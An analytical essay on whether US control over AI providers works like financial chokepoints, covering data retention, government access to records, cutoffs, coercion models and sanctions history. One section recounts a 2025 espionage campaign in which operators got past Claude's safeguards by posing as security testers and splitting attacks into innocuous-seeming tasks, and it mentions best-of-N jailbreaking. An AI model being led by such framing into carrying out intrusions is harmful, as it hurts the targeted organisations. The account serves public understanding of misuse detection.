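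Anthropic introduced the rule because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

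Anthropic designed the rule for safety, but it also created a month of records that a court or an agency could demand. Courts can also make companies keep records longer. In 2025, during a copyright suit by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect its zero-retention customers, because it had never stored their data.

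### How the US government can obtain the records

Anthropic and OpenAI describe similar legal routes in their reports on government requests.

| Legal route | What the government can obtain |
|---|---|
| Subpoena | Account details such as a name, email address or payment record |
| Search warrant | Prompts, answers and files |
| Preservation request | Nothing at first, but the provider keeps the data while the agency seeks a subpoena or warrant |
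| National security letter | Limited information about a user's identity |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Account details and content |

The most important legal route to foreign customers' data is Section 702 of FISA, the basis for PRISM. A federal court approves the collection once a year, without issuing a warrant for each target. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies use it to obtain the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners abroad every year. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this material. Congress was about to let the section lapse on 12 June 2026, the day of the order against Anthropic. Companies still had to turn over data, because the law allows collection to continue until the court's latest approval expires.

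Moving data abroad does not necessarily put it beyond American reach. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires American communications and cloud providers to produce data under their control even when the servers are abroad. Canada, for example, committed $2 billion to its own AI infrastructure but relies on American cloud companies to operate key facilities, as Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* points out. France's defense ministry hired the French developer Mistral and keeps its military intelligence on French servers.

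OpenAI and Anthropic report few ordinary demands for content. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 demands and disclosed data from 84 accounts, while Anthropic received two demands, covering eight accounts. OpenAI's count rose to 146 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

The law allows companies to report national security demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 demands, affecting 0 to 249 accounts, for the second half of 2025. Anthropic's latest figures, for 2024, are 0 to 99 demands and 0 to 99 accounts. These ranges all include zero, so they don't confirm that an intelligence agency obtained anything, but their upper limits rule out mass collection through such demands at either company in those periods.

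### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into the computers of about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the operators deceived Claude by telling it that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Their software also divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate individually.

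Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At its busiest, the group sent several requests a second.

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, investigators traced the operation, closed accounts as they found them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. They could identify the group's targets, follow its methods and see how it sorted stolen data by intelligence value. Outsiders rarely see a foreign state's spying in such detail while it is under way. The investigators also used Claude to analyze the enormous amount of data, so a provider no longer needs a large staff to analyze its traffic.

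But Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude. It found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, and it could not see what those teams did elsewhere. It also detected the campaign too late to prevent the first break-ins. SWIFT carried messages for nearly every bank, whereas each AI provider sees only its own users, so a government would need records from several companies to get a similarly broad view.

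An AI provider can learn about a user's other activities even when its model refuses a request. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had declined to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert influence operations, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

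### What reaches the government

In both cases, the company detected the activity itself. Anthropic also shared information about the 2025 campaign with the authorities, and it has since formally committed to such sharing. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government lifted the June 2026 order after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to report malicious activity to it. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to notify officials of significant misuse patterns and to give them its threat intelligence reports before publication.

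These commitments give the government regular information about misuse but do not require Anthropic to hand over the ordinary work of a foreign bank or ministry. However, the company has some discretion over what counts as misuse, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the specific criteria it uses to classify activity as unsafe.

None of these documents provides evidence that a US agency has used AI traffic to spy on a provider's foreign customers. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Using the model this way is different from reading other users' prompts.

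It is well documented that providers store sensitive records, that US law offers ways to obtain them, and that companies report some foreign users to the authorities. These records could also be used to learn a foreign government's negotiating position, for example, though no such case is publicly known. The lack of public evidence is only weak reassurance, because the Treasury used SWIFT's records in secret for years.

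### Watching or cutting off

When a provider closes an account, it also stops being able to see what the user does. Anthropic's ban on the espionage group stopped the attacks running through the group's accounts, but Anthropic could no longer see what the group did next. Cutting off a whole country would have the same effect, because its engineers and officials would send their questions to other models, possibly on machines that no American company runs.

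A government therefore has a reason to keep adversaries connected, provided they use the service for work worth watching. The 2025 campaign suggests some will. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and openly monitors for misuse, but the group used Claude anyway. Either it trusted its false identities or it thought the model was worth the risk. Other intelligence services may be more careful now that Anthropic has published so much about what it saw.

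The argument against keeping adversaries connected is that access itself helps them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* warns that an adversary could gain a technical consultant, available at any time, to help improve and troubleshoot its weapons designs. The Law Reform Institute tested this risk by asking models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment, without trying to get around safeguards. Every model produced, in at least one category, information that US arms export rules would probably cover. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the experiment did not establish that the information was accurate enough to use.

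Surveillance does not undo help that a model has already given. An American analyst might later read a missile engineer's conversation with a model, but the engineer would still have the solution. However, such help leaves little evidence outside the provider's records, unlike a shipment or a meeting, so the government could lose its best chance of learning about the project if it cut off the engineer's access.

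The better choice depends largely on the available substitutes. If an open-weight model can do the same task, a cutoff denies the adversary little and gives up information. The case for a cutoff is stronger when only an American model can do the task, because continued access then gives the adversary more. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the US government denied access to Anthropic models in June 2026 because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy them. Eighteen days later the government accepted restored access with better safeguards and a duty to report, but kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

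A provider can also block a task without removing the user. When Fable 5's safety system detects a potentially dangerous cybersecurity request, it sends the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Because the user stays connected, Anthropic can still look for patterns in what they try to do. This reduces the tradeoff between stopping misuse and observing it, but only for requests that the system recognizes as dangerous, and the 2025 group got as far as it did by making each request look harmless.

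### Leaving to avoid being watched

Customers of an AI service usually cannot tell whether a government is reading their records, so they have to plan for the possibility. Unlike the inmates of Bentham's prison, they can leave, and they may do so without any proof of surveillance.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of Anthropic's retention rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, refused to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". OpenAI later promised approved business customers zero retention with its most capable models.

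Anthropic changed course in September 2026. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers keep the monitoring records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Software looks for misuse and alerts the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers on the design and offered eligible ones zero retention until the system was ready. The 30-day rule remained the default for everyone else and also applied to Fable 5.2, released in November.

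Many of these customers were American companies concerned about client confidentiality and their own regulators. Their reaction is good evidence that businesses will give up a better model to protect their data, but it doesn't show how many foreign customers fear American intelligence. It also shows that competition can weaken the panopticon effect even if no customers leave, because providers win business by storing less data. How much less they can see is still somewhat uncertain. The monitoring software still has to read the data, and neither company has explained in detail how this will work or whether a court could obtain records on a customer's servers through a suit against the provider.

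Zero retention also has limits. OpenAI says its staff cannot see these customers' conversations except where federal law requires it. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's Bedrock platform has a similar setting that keeps requests and answers out of lasting storage and does not share them with the model's developer. A demand for old conversations would then yield little, but new ones would still pass through machines that an American company operates.

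If the Frankfurt bank ran Kimi on its own machines, neither an American provider nor Moonshot would receive its prompts. Publishing the weights therefore does not let China see what foreign users do with their copies. But if the bank used Kimi through Moonshot's own service, it would be sending its documents to a Chinese company instead of an American one.

Local hosting hides attackers too. If the 2025 group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI provider could have detected the attack, and only the targets' own security teams could have caught it. They would have had some chance. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to switch to local hosting first, so an American provider could keep most of its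 customers and still lose the ones an intelligence agency most wanted to watch.

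## The argument that using the chokepoint weakens it

Customers who leave an American AI provider to avoid surveillance also put themselves beyond the reach of a cutoff. If cutoffs give customers a further reason to leave, a government that uses its leverage will gradually lose it. The self-limiting argument is that using a chokepoint causes this erosion, and that states foresee it and hold back. It has six steps:

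1. A cutoff, or the threat of one, shows users that they could lose access.
2. Users have alternatives or can build them.
3. Enough users move to those alternatives.
4. Their exit reduces the state's leverage.
5. The state foresees this and values the lost leverage more than what a cutoff would gain.
6. The state therefore holds back.

The first four steps imply that using the chokepoint weakens it. Concluding that a government will hold back also requires the fifth step, because a government that overlooks the loss, or cares little about it, will use the chokepoint anyway.

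### Where the argument comes from

Farrell and Newman ended their 2019 article by predicting that using a chokepoint would weaken it. States that had suffered a cutoff or feared one might withdraw from a network, try to reshape it, or look for ways to turn it against the state at its center. They cited Vladimir Putin's 2014 remark that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Following Drezner, they thought the greatest danger was that allies would defect, because Western European countries control some important hubs or could credibly build their own.

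Officials also advised restraint. In a 2016 speech, US Treasury Secretary Jack Lew warned that overusing sanctions could undermine America's leading position in the world economy and make sanctions less effective, VOA reported. Tasnim's *US Treasury Chief Warns US Sanctions Can Backfire*, which draws on a Financial Times report, quotes him as saying that foreign companies might avoid the dollar if they thought sanctions unjustified. Lew foresaw erosion, but his warning suggests he did not expect the fear of it to restrain officials automatically.

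In *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025), Farrell and Newman argued that the United States had to adapt to a world in which other powers hold chokepoints too. *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Farrell 2025) quotes their charge that the Trump administration was pursuing short-term deals and "poisoning the economic and technological hubs that it still controls". They also observed that, after China used its hold on rare earths, the United States was scaling back some of its own threats to persuade adversaries not to cripple parts of the US economy. Fear of retaliation can restrain a state even if nobody leaves its hub, so a government's restraint is not by itself evidence that using a chokepoint weakens it.

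Their other essay, *The Enshittification of American Power* (2025), gives a reason to doubt that users will leave. The writer Cory Doctorow coined "enshittification" in 2022 to describe how online platforms attract users with generous terms, wait until leaving is difficult, and then exploit them. Farrell and Newman apply the idea to American military hardware, the dollar and satellite networks. If the comparison is right, a dominant state can treat its users badly for a long time before it loses them.

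### What users learn from a cutoff

Customers know what the law permits, but they have to guess how willing officials are to use it. A cutoff gives them evidence about that willingness. This evidence is new even to those who already knew from the SWIFT cases that Washington could close a hub, and to governments that had been funding their own AI projects since well before June 2026.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much difference the evidence can make. Suppose that a customer sees two possibilities. An aggressive government would cut off customers like this one with a probability of 20 percent a year, and a cautious government with a probability of 1 percent. The customer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the government is aggressive. The estimated risk of a cutoff is then

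0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9% a year.

If a cutoff happens, the customer should put the chance that the government is aggressive at 0.02/0.029, or about 69 percent. The estimated risk of a cutoff in the next year then rises to about 14 percent. A second cutoff would raise it only to about 20 percent, which fits Drezner's suggestion that the first use of a hub does the most damage. After one cutoff, the estimated risk would take about 14 years without another to fall back to 2.9 percent.

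A customer who was already 90 percent sure that the government was aggressive would have estimated the risk at 18 percent, and the first cutoff would raise that estimate by less than 2 percentage points. A cutoff therefore changes estimates most among customers who had trusted the United States, such as companies in allied countries, and least among those in China, where companies and officials had long prepared for restrictions.

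### Whether enough users leave

A chokepoint gives a state strong leverage only over users who cannot easily leave, so the state loses little leverage when users who can easily leave do so. This objection to the argument that using a chokepoint weakens it holds mostly in the short term. Users who are stuck today can have alternatives in a year or a decade, and a state that wants to keep its leverage has to care about what they do in the meantime. In AI, a customer who can accept a slightly older model needs little time to switch, while a country that wants to train its own may need many years.

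Users may stay on a platform even when they could leave. *The Enshittification of American Power* attributes this to a combination of network effects, high switching costs and the difficulty of getting everyone to move together. Only switching costs apply strongly to AI models, so a government's leverage over users of AI models is easier to erode than its leverage over banks that use SWIFT.

A customer can also reduce its dependence without leaving. Suppose a cutoff would cost a company $1 million, and keeping a second model tested and ready would avoid the whole loss. At a risk of 2.9 percent a year, this backup is worth $29,000 a year, and at 14 percent it is worth about $140,000. If the backup costs $100,000 a year, the company will pay for it only after the first cutoff. It may then keep buying the American service, and the provider's sales figures will not change, but a threat to end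 that service will have lost most of its force.

### How a dominant state extracts concessions

The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger have modeled how a dominant state, which they call a hegemon, gets concessions from foreign companies. Their two main papers describe different kinds of threat.

In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), the state's power comes from coordinating many suppliers. A company that buys on credit might take the goods and not pay, so each supplier accepts an order only if the company would lose more in future business than it could gain by cheating. Suppose future business with each of two suppliers is worth 10 to the company, and it could gain 12 by cheating supplier A and 4 by cheating supplier B. Supplier A refuses the order because the company would gain more than it lost. If the state gets both suppliers to agree to drop any customer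 that cheats either of them, the company could gain at most 16 by cheating both and would lose 20, so both suppliers can safely accept.

The company is better off because it can place an order that was impossible before. The state asks for something in return, such as money, a political favor or an end to dealings with a rival. A company that refuses keeps the business it already had. The company will therefore agree to any demand if the new business is worth more to it than what it gives up, and it has little reason to leave the arrangement.

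The threat in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, is harsher and closer to a cutoff of AI. A company that refuses the state's demand loses access to everything the state controls. Let V be the company's profit with access, V° its profit without access, and T the cost of the state's demand. The company accepts if

V − T ≥ V°

so the most that the state can extract is V − V°. This gap is the state's power over the company. The state can increase it by making its own service more valuable or by making the company's alternatives worse.

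Suppose a foreign bank earns 100 a year with an American payment service and 70 with a domestic one. The United States can demand concessions that cost the bank up to 30. If it demands all 30, the bank keeps 70 and gains nothing from using the American service.

### Why governments push their companies to leave

The bank's government can foresee this demand and knows that it will leave the bank with 70. The government can help only by raising what the bank could earn without the American service. Every bank that uses the American service leaves the domestic one smaller and less useful to other banks. If the government made all its banks use the domestic service, that service might improve until each bank earned 80. Each bank would then be 10 better off, although the total income from each bank's business would have fallen from 100 to 80.

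No bank would do this by itself, because one bank's choice barely changes the quality of the domestic service, so Clayton and colleagues expect governments to step in with subsidies and restrictions. In the basic version of their model, each country's best policy is to subsidize the domestic service and ban the foreign one. The dominant state then loses all its power. Every country would have been better off with no dominant state to guard against, even if governments did not cooperate.

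Each departure can also encourage the next. The American service becomes less useful as banks in other countries abandon it, so the remaining banks lose less by leaving. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

They describe the complete break as an extreme result. In their general model, if a government's policies cannot change prices or the quality of the alternatives, its best response to a coercive foreign state is to do nothing. Its companies would still have to make concessions, but forcing them to use a worse alternative would not improve their position.

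In this model, a small country whose companies would fall back on Kimi gains little by banning Claude, because a few more users would not make Kimi noticeably better. A country trying to support its own developer has a stronger motive, since local customers would pay to train the next local model. The theory therefore predicts more protection where governments want national AI developers than where they are content to download foreign weights. A weaker form of the doom loop is also possible, because American developers that lose foreign income have less to spend on staying ahead.

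Clayton and colleagues also assume that a company that loses access can fully adjust its purchases, which leaves out the first weeks of disruption. A bank whose software could stop working overnight has a reason to prepare, even if its government has no reason to intervene.

A dominant state can try to slow this down by keeping its exports cheap, so that foreign alternatives never grow large enough to compete. Clayton and colleagues suggest this as a motive for Chinese manufacturing subsidies. The state can also use its remaining leverage to keep others from turning to its rivals. The *Framework* analyzes American pressure on European governments and companies to stop using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. It treats such equipment as more useful when more countries adopt it, so success in Europe would also make the equipment less attractive in places where Washington had no influence.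 The tactic would be less effective against open-weight models, which lack this network effect.

### How much leverage a small exit costs

If a tenth of a country's business moves elsewhere, it might seem that the state keeps nine-tenths of its leverage. Clayton and colleagues find that it can keep much less. In a simple case of their formula, the harm that a state can threaten by withholding a product is proportional to

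−ln(1 − ω) / (σ − 1)

where ω is the share of a country's imports of that product that the state controls, and σ measures how easily buyers can replace one country's version with another's. The harm grows without limit as ω approaches 1, because the last remaining alternatives are worth the most to someone who has lost everything else. Setting the harm at 100 for a share of 90 percent gives the following values.

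| Share of imports that the state controls | Harm that it can threaten |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 100 |
| 80 percent | 70 |
| 70 percent | 52 |
| 60 percent | 40 |
| 50 percent | 30 |

The first ten points of lost share reduce the state's leverage by 30 on this scale, while the last ten in the table reduce it by only 10. Whoever gains the business does not gain all the leverage the state loses. If a single rival's share rises from 10 to 20 percent, its leverage rises only from about 5 to 10. A country can thus become much safer from one power without becoming equally exposed to another.

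The other part of the formula explains why finance is such a strong weapon. Clayton and colleagues set σ at 1.78 for financial services, where good alternatives are hard to find, and at 6 for other goods and services. In this simple case, controlling the same share gives about six times as much power in finance per dollar the target spends on imports. They find that in 2019 the United States and its allies often controlled more than 80 or 90 percent of the financial services that a country imported. China's power came almost entirely from manufactured goods.

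They did not estimate σ for AI services. It is probably high for routine work, since many models can do it, and low for tasks that only the newest models can do. The shape of the curve suggests that the US government has more to lose from new competitors in AI chips than in cloud computing, where American companies hold a smaller share of the market.

The calculation assumes that a small supplier can take on new customers without raising its prices. That assumption is reasonable if the United States cuts off one small country. If it cut off many at once, they would all turn to the same few alternatives. Moonshot ran short of computing capacity even without such a rush. Open weights help only customers who can find chips to run the models.

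The government loses no leverage when customers move between companies it can reach, such as from Anthropic to OpenAI. Its leverage falls only when customers move to an alternative it cannot reach, or at least have one ready.

### What the loss is worth to the state

Even a large loss of leverage may be a price worth paying. Suppose that a hub is worth V a year to the state that controls it, and that a cutoff permanently destroys a share x of this value from next year onward. The state gives a benefit received next year only a fraction d of the weight it gives the same benefit now, a benefit in two years d², and so on. This fraction is the discount factor. The cost of the cutoff is then

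xV(d + d² + d³ + …) = xV·d/(1 − d).

If V = 100 and x = 0.1, the state loses 10 a year. With a discount factor of d = 0.9, the present value of that loss is 90, so a cutoff that gains 60 is a mistake. An official who cares much less about the future, with d = 0.5, values the same loss at only 10 and goes ahead. The official would hold back only if d were at least 0.86.

The outcome also depends on how long the hub will last. If it is losing 40 percent of its value every year for other reasons, a cutoff destroys less. With d = 0.9, the loss is about 12.

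| Illustration, with V = 100 | Cost of the cutoff | Does it deter a cutoff worth 60? |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1, d = 0.9 | 90 | Yes |
| x = 0.1, d = 0.5 | 10 | No |
| x = 0.1, d = 0.9, hub fading by 40 percent a year | about 12 | No |
| x = 0.1, d = 0.9, customers return after three years | about 24 | No |
| x = 0.3, d = 0.9 | 270 | Yes |

The self-limiting argument is weaker when a government expects to lose its lead soon. Drezner expected states to hesitate when a new technology could displace their hub, but if the displacement will happen regardless, the state has a reason to use its leverage while it still can. In AI, this applies more to any single model's lead than to the American lead as a whole, which new releases keep renewing.

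The last row of the table uses the curve for market share. The value of x is the share of leverage lost, which can be much larger than the share of customers. If a state loses 30 percent of its leverage when its market share falls from 90 to 80 percent, x is 0.3 and the loss is three times as great.

The gain from a cutoff can also be far larger than 60. Some officials in the Biden administration thought that AI might soon begin to improve itself or reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), with broadly human-level abilities, and Farrell suspects that this belief was the main reason for their controls on chips. On this view, if the United States got there first, losing its leverage over China would be trivial by comparison. Farrell doubted that AGI was close and that governments could control future technologies so easily. He wrote in 2025, before the models in the June 2026 order existed,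 so his doubt about the timing carries less weight now. The belief could still justify only some cutoffs, because keeping chips from a rival might help win such a race, but cutting off a bank in Frankfurt would do very little.

The people who decide on a cutoff may not bear the losses it causes. A security agency benefits at once, while the losses fall on companies and later governments. In the formula, this has the same effect as a low value of d.

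### Use, threat and mere possibility

The value of x should include only the erosion the cutoff itself causes. Customers may leave because a government has cut someone off, because it has threatened to, or because they know it could.

A cutoff forces its targets to find another supplier at once. Some will stay with the new one, since returning would mean switching again. Customers elsewhere also raise their estimate of the risk that they will be cut off.

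A threat doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so it doesn't force anyone to switch suppliers. But it gives the target time to prepare, which can make it a worse choice than a sudden cutoff if the target refuses. A threat that succeeds can do little to weaken the chokepoint. In the models of Clayton and colleagues, the state never has to carry out a threat, because it asks for no more than the target will accept. If the state makes its demand in private, customers in other countries may not find out.

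The possibility of a cutoff can weaken a chokepoint even without a threat. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* models only this kind of erosion. In the model, governments protect themselves before the dominant state has demanded anything. They don't need an incident to alert them, because they already understand the state's power and expect it to use that power fully.

Erosion of this kind weakens the case for restraint, because restraint does not keep customers who are leaving over what American law allows. Suppose the hub in the example will lose 10 every year from now on, but 8 of this comes from such customers. The cutoff causes only the remaining 2. With d = 0.9, the total loss from the cutoff is 18 instead of 90, and a gain of 60 easily outweighs it.

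The three causes affect one another. Customers judge what a government might do partly by what it has done, so a long record of restraint can make the legal power seem less threatening. But in the earlier example, even a customer who started out fairly trusting needed 14 years without another cutoff to regain that trust after a single one.

### Why a dominant state may bind itself

In the model, the dominant state knows that other governments will protect themselves but still does not moderate its demands. The other governments set their policies first, and those policies are fixed by the time the state makes its demands, so moderation would gain it nothing. Everyone knows this in advance, so other governments would not believe a promise of moderation unless something enforced it.

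The state would do better if it could make such a promise. In the payment example, the bank's government moves it to the domestic service, where it earns 80, and the United States gets nothing. If the United States could bind itself to take no more than 10 percent of what the bank earns, the bank would keep the American service. It would earn 100, give up 10 and have 90 left, so both sides would gain from the limit on American power.

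Clayton and colleagues prove a version of this result for a world with a very large number of countries. If the dominant state commits to taking a sufficiently small but nonzero share of foreign companies' profits, both it and the other countries are better off than if it makes no commitment. The other countries still tax the dominant state's service somewhat, but they no longer ban it. In the general model, a looser limit allows larger concessions but provokes more protective measures, and the best limit balances the two. How much the state gains by binding itself depends on how strongly other countries would otherwise respond.

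The authors see international organizations such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization as possible commitments of this kind. They argue that rules restraining a great power can serve its interests by persuading other countries to keep depending on it. They also suggest that the recent rise in economic threats may reflect a weaker commitment to such rules in both Washington and Beijing.

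Their model is about how much a state demands, whereas an AI customer worries mainly about whether the service will continue. An equivalent promise for AI might bar cutoffs of named allies or guarantee several months' notice. Notice would help most customers a great deal, since a substitute for their current model is usually only months away, but for the same reason the state would give up much of the leverage of a sudden cutoff. An administration that can order a cutoff overnight can also withdraw its own assurances just as quickly, so the promise would need a firmer basis, such as a statute or treaty, which would be harder to undo.

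Repeated dealings might give a state a reason to protect its reputation even without a formal promise, but neither model includes this incentive. In the *Framework*, the relationship between buyers and suppliers continues indefinitely, but the dominant state cannot commit to its future demands. In the *Theory*, the game is played only once. A state that relies on its reputation has to start building it before its customers have paid for alternatives, because a country that has built its own data centers will probably keep using them even if Washington later becomes more trustworthy.

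## What happened when other chokepoints were used

Governments have held power over payment networks, satellite navigation, commercial satellites, AI chips and office software. In each field, some users or their governments responded by building or buying alternatives. This took anywhere from days to decades, and how much leverage remained also varied widely.

### Financial sanctions on Iran and Russia

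In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened foreign banks that paid for it. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than 1 million in 2013. Because the measures took effect together, nobody can say how much of the fall came from losing access to SWIFT.

Iran's oil exports recovered after the 2015 nuclear agreement, then fell again to less than half a million barrels a day when the United States restored its sanctions in 2018. By 2024 they were back to about 1.5 million. Nearly all of this oil went to China, mostly to small refiners that paid through banks with little business in dollars. Iran took about five years to rebuild its sales this way, and it had to accept lower prices.

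European governments tried to help Iran trade without dollars. In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX, which would let Europeans trade with Iran without sending money across the border. A European firm selling medicine to Iran would collect its payment from another European firm that owed money for Iranian goods. A partner organization in Tehran would settle accounts the same way on the Iranian side. INSTEX completed only one sale, in March 2020, for medical goods worth about €500,000. Its owners closed it in 2023.

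INSTEX's owners blamed Iran for blocking further deals, but a more basic problem was that the United States could punish any company that traded with Iran, whichever payment channel it used. Most large European companies stayed away because the American market was worth far more to them than the Iranian one.

Russia had more time to prepare. *Доля евро в расчетах через SWIFT достигла исторического минимума* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, traces the alternatives to SWIFT back to 2014, when Western countries first threatened to disconnect Russia. This is correct for Russia's own messaging system, but China had decided to build its payment system two years earlier. In 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the EU disconnected designated Russian banks, as Voronoi's *Charted* (2026) recounts. The Russian system kept messages moving inside the country, but it could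 do much less for trade because few foreign banks had joined it.

Russia had also tried to protect its reserves, the foreign money and gold that a central bank holds for emergencies. It cut the dollar's share from more than 40 percent in early 2018 to about 11 percent at the start of 2022. Much of the money went into euros, which the EU then froze. In total, Western governments froze about $300 billion, close to half of Russia's reserves. Moving from dollars to euros had given Russia almost no protection because the US and the EU acted together, but they could not reach its gold and yuan.

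The United States could use the dollar against Russia even when Russians made payments in other currencies. In December 2023 it threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Many Chinese banks then delayed or refused payments from Russia, including payments in yuan, rather than risk losing their own access to dollars.

### The yuan and the dollar since the sanctions

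China's alternative, the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), is growing quickly. It processed 182.8 trillion yuan (about $27.4 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a Bloomberg count in 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026). 经济日报's *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026) reported that CIPS had 1,853 participants by the end of August, but only 211 connected directly and the rest connected through one of those 211.

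CIPS also depends on SWIFT, the network it could replace, which still carries the messages for a large proportion of its transactions (FXC Intelligence, 2026). That proportion is probably falling. The yuan's share of payments on SWIFT has dropped since July 2024 while CIPS has set records, and researchers at the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, conclude that more yuan payments now bypass SWIFT.

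Not all of this growth comes from fear of sanctions. Goldman Sachs found that bond investment had become the largest cross-border use of the yuan, at 46 percent of transactions. The yuan's share of payments for China's own goods trade rose from 13 percent in 2019 to 30 percent, which is more consistent with exit.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar's share of payments on SWIFT | About 40 percent, January 2022 | 51.3 percent, October 2026 |
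| Yuan's share of payments on SWIFT | 4.74 percent, July 2024 | 2.95 percent, October 2026 |
| Dollar's share of reserves | 62.48 percent, early 2018 | 56.70 percent, mid-2026 |

The first two rows overstate the dollar's position because they omit payments made outside SWIFT. SWIFT's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026) warns that its shares can change when banks send more or fewer messages through the network, even if they use the same currencies. *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* (Ding, 2026) reports that China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, puts the yuan at 6 to 7 percent of global payments when CIPS and banks' internal networks are included. Even by his figures, the yuan's share is small for an economy that produces about 19 percent of the world's output.

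The dollar's share of reserves fell by nearly 6 percentage points in about eight years, according to International Monetary Fund figures reported in ActionForex's *IMF* for 2018 and EconoTimes' *Dollar's Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026) for 2026. Some of the fall may not reflect any decision to sell dollars, because the dollars in a central bank's reserves become a smaller share of the total when the dollar loses value against the euro. Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025) found in *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* that exchange rates explained nearly all of one such fall in 2025.

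Governments have also moved dollars to places the reserve figures leave out, such as state banks and public pension funds, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026). China's state banks report $3.3 trillion in foreign assets, almost as much as its central bank, and hold about 70 percent of their offshore foreign-currency assets in dollars. The manager of China's official reserves has also moved funds from American custodians to European ones. This move makes an order from Washington alone harder to carry out, but Russia's experience suggests it would not help if Europe joined in.

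Most of the money that has left the dollar has not gone to the yuan, which made up only about 2 percent of reserves at the end of 2025, below its 2022 peak, according to Bursa's *The US dollar continues to dominate central bank foreign exchange reserves*. Gold is a more serious alternative because a country can keep it at home. *For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars* (Mann, 2026) reports that, for the first time, more of the ninety central banks and wealth funds surveyed planned to cut their dollar holdings over the next decade than to raise them.

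Fourteen years after SWIFT first disconnected Iranian banks, the United States has lost some of its power over trade that China and its partners can settle in yuan, but it has kept most of it over banks and companies that also need dollars.

### Satellite navigation

The American Global Positioning System (GPS) is free to use, and for years the US military deliberately degraded the civilian signal, which could cause position errors of up to 100 meters. It stopped in May 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that the possibility of being cut off was enough to make allies and rivals build their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

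The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, and governments approved the main development money in 2002 despite American objections. Its first services began in December 2016, and it had cost more than €10 billion by about 2020. Fear of dependence was a strong motive, but European governments also wanted jobs and a share of the market for navigation equipment.

The original plan relied on companies to pay for much of the system, but it collapsed in 2007, largely because the companies saw little profit in competing with a free signal. Taxpayers covered the whole cost instead. This fits Clayton and colleagues' prediction that governments will pay for an alternative that no individual user would pay for.

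China began work on BeiDou in 1994, offered a regional service from 2012 and completed global coverage in 2020. Chinese officers have blamed the loss of GPS for missiles that went astray near Taiwan in 1996, though no independent source has confirmed this.

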